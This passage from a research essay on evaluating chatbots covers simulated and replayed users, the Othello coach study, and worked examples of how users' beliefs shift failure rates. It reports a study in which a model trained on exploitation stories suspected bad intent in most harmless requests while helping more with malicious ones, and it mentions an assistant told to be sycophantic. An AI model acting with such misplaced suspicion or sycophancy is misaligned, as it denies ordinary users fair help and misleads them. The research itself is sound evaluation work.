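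Anyone running that test would also need to check that simulated users given a belief write like people who hold it. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) includes a check of this sort, comparing simulated users set to have high or low trust in AI with people in corresponding groups. The simulated users described their own next action in 23.8 per cent of utterances, while people did so in 1.3 per cent.

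Simulated users may also fail to reproduce changes in belief. When Yan and colleagues told the assistant to be sycophantic, it presented itself as having a mind 15.2 points more often, but the simulated users treated it as having one only 1.0 point more often, which could be due to chance. Ibrahim and colleagues found that real people saw a chatbot as more human when it behaved in more humanlike ways. But the two studies measured different things, since the first counted phrases and the second asked for ratings. Some simulated users did ask how the assistant knew when it mentioned facts they had never told it.

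Asking people to read simulated conversations does not solve this problem. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) showed 3,646 people in four countries conversations in which a chatbot acted as a companion, for example by validating the user or claiming a relationship. On average, these behaviours made the chatbot seem less humanlike, less likeable and less trustworthy. People may be put off when they see a chatbot call a stranger "dear", but not when they receive the same attention themselves.

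### Rewriting one message and replaying it

Replaying conversations does not require inventing a user. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used replay to study how the wording of a request affects the help people get. Participants worked on a puzzle in the board game Othello with GPT-5.5 as a coach, then on two more without it. Those who asked the coach for a move more often did worse on the later puzzles, while those who explained their thinking more often did better.

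Li and colleagues first tried simulating the players, but the simulation got an important pattern backwards. When real players thought aloud, the coach was less likely to name the best move. When simulated players did so, it was more likely to. The researchers therefore returned to the real messages:

1. They took a message that a participant had typed during the game.
2. They had GPT-5.6 Luna change one feature of it. For example, "Would a7 be a good move now?" became "What would be a good move now?"
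3. They sent the original and the rewritten message to the coach, each with the same instructions, board and earlier conversation.
4. They compared how often the replies named the best move.

They repeated this with four models as the coach:

| Replies that named the best move | Player asked about a particular move | Rewritten to ask for a move |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 88% |
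| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 28% |

This is strong evidence for the second link. Only the wording of the model's input changed, so it must have caused the difference, apart from some random variation between replies. The rewritten messages also resemble oracle messages, although a personal decision, unlike a board position, may not have a best option.

The size of the effect depends on the model and on the earlier conversation. When Li and colleagues made the opposite change, turning requests for a move into questions about a particular move, GPT-5.5 still named the best move 74 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent. The figure was 46 per cent for players who had asked about a particular move themselves. Perhaps the earlier conversation had already made the coach likely to treat the next message as a request for the answer. Luna also had to supply a move for the player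 to ask about, and if it chose a bad one, the coach had a reason to suggest another.

When another set of rewrites changed questions about the next move into questions about the last one, GPT-5.5 described the board in 94 per cent of its replies, up from 16 per cent. This is unsurprising, because "What would you recommend now?" and "How did b7 turn out?" are different questions.

### What a replayed user cannot do

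A replayed user cannot react to the new reply. Suppose a player originally asked for a move, was told "c8" and answered "Thanks, I'll play c8." If the rewritten question leads the coach to ask what the player thinks of the corners, the recorded answer no longer makes sense. Anthis and colleagues make the same criticism of a large dataset whose creators sent recorded messages one after another to new chatbots, so that the later messages were responses to replies the new chatbots had never given.

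Replay is therefore most reliable for a single reply, and Li and colleagues limit their causal claim to the coach's immediate response. They did not show that asking differently would have helped anyone play better later. Replay also leaves out the first link, because it shows the effect of a message but not who would send it. Researchers could add that link by randomly assigning people different descriptions of a chatbot, collecting their opening messages, and sending those messages to the same model.

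### What a model infers from earlier requests

A model can reply differently to the same message depending on who it thinks sent it. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) studied how descriptions of AI users in a model's training affect what it later expects of them. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented articles and reports. In one set, people mostly used AI to help others, and in another they mostly used it to exploit others. The third described people who wanted to advance their own legitimate goals, and the fourth described people who just wanted to finish a task.

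The researchers then gave each copy requests that could have a good or a bad purpose, along with five earlier requests from the same fictional user. The earlier requests suggested that the user wanted either to help people or to exploit them. Earlier requests that suggested exploitation raised the probability that a copy would attribute bad intent to the new request by 0.26 to 0.29, compared with those that suggested helpfulness. The exception was the copy trained on stories of exploitation, whose judgement did not change.

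Even without any record, that copy attributed bad intent to 99 per cent of the ambiguous requests and 78 per cent of the harmless ones, while the other models did so for at most 2 per cent of the harmless ones. An exploitative record could hardly make it more suspicious, but a helpful record could have made it less so and did not. Despite its suspicion, it helped with malicious requests more often than the original model did.

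The result shows how a user's past belief might continue to affect replies after the user has abandoned it, although few real histories are as consistent as the five earlier requests. Someone who spent a week trying to provoke a chatbot because they thought it was a character with a secret might later ask it a sincere question. If the service keeps notes on earlier conversations, the model may treat that question as another provocation. A test that sends only the question, or a replay that leaves out the notes, would not detect this.

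### How the mix of messages changes a failure rate

Even if a model's behaviour on each kind of message stays the same, its overall failure rate depends on how often people send each kind. Suppose that a model fails on 30 per cent of oracle messages and 5 per cent of all others. These rates are invented, but the shares of oracle messages come from Cheng and colleagues' label experiment:

- Partner labelled AI: 0.200 × 30% + 0.800 × 5% = 10.0%
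- Partner labelled human: 0.111 × 30% + 0.889 × 5% = 7.8%

A static test without oracle messages would give a rate of 5 per cent, and one with only oracle messages would give 30 per cent. Each rate would be correct for its own prompts, but neither would predict the rate for either group of users. If the developer published both rates, anyone who knew how often their users sent oracle messages could calculate the overall rate.

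The difference between 10.0 and 7.8 per cent is also hard to detect. A live-user test would need about 2,600 messages from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it at the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would need more if messages from the same person resemble each other, as they usually do. Measuring the share of oracle messages and the failure rate for each kind of message would show where the difference came from.

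### How failures can build up during a conversation

In a second invented example, beliefs change during the conversation. All users start by seeing the chatbot as a tool. After each turn, 5 per cent of those who still do come to see it as a person, and nobody changes back or leaves. The chatbot fails on 1 per cent of turns with users who see it as a tool and 10 per cent of turns with users who see it as a person, because the two groups write different messages.

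At turn *t*, the share of users who see a person is 1 − 0.95^(*t*−1). The failure rate is therefore

1% + 9% × (1 − 0.95^(*t*−1))

| Turn | Users who see a person | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 37.0% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 62.3% | 6.6% |

Adding the rates for all 20 turns gives an average of 0.85 failures per conversation. A developer who tested only the first turn would find a 1 per cent failure rate and predict 0.20 failures over 20 turns, less than a quarter of the actual average.

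Suppose a second model has the same failure rates with each group, but its warmer manner leads 10 per cent of the remaining users to see it as a person after each turn, instead of 5 per cent. It would average 1.21 failures per conversation. A test that sent both models the same messages would show no difference, because the models differ only in what their replies lead users to believe.

Real users' beliefs don't necessarily move steadily in one direction. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, simulated users' tendency to treat the assistant as having a mind usually peaked in the second exchange and then declined. Real users may also become disillusioned or leave. Researchers would have to measure beliefs throughout the conversation to know which pattern applies.

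### A test that includes users' beliefs

A live-user test could do this without needing to be very large:

1. **Sample beliefs.** Before the chat, researchers ask people what they take the system to be. They recruit enough people who see a tool, a person, an authority or a character, and estimate how common each view is among the service's actual users.
2. **Vary the description.** Within each of these groups, they randomly assign people to read different accurate descriptions of the same model, or none. One might stress that it predicts text, and another that its developer trained it to play an assistant character. The model receives no information about which description a person read.
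3. **Measure beliefs during the chat.** They ask a short question about the system before the first message and again after turns 5, 10 and 20. Some participants answer it only at the end, because the question itself may change how people think about the chatbot.
4. **Score the replies.** They decide in advance what counts as a failure. The people who score the replies do not know what the user believed or had read.
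5. **Report results by belief and by turn.** They give the failure rate for each belief at each stage, along with the number of people still taking part. They also give an overall rate that reflects how common each belief is among actual users.

The sampling covers strong beliefs that people already hold, which a description may not create, but only the randomly assigned descriptions can show cause and effect.

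With 200 people for each belief, a true failure rate of 10 per cent would usually appear as between 6 and 14 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish 10 per cent from 1 per cent, as in the second example, but not from 7.8 per cent, as in the first.

Simulation and replay can reduce the cost. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. When a developer updates the model, replaying the saved opening messages would show whether its first replies have changed. Testing later turns would require new participants, because the updated model's replies may change users' beliefs and lead them to send messages that aren't in the saved conversations.
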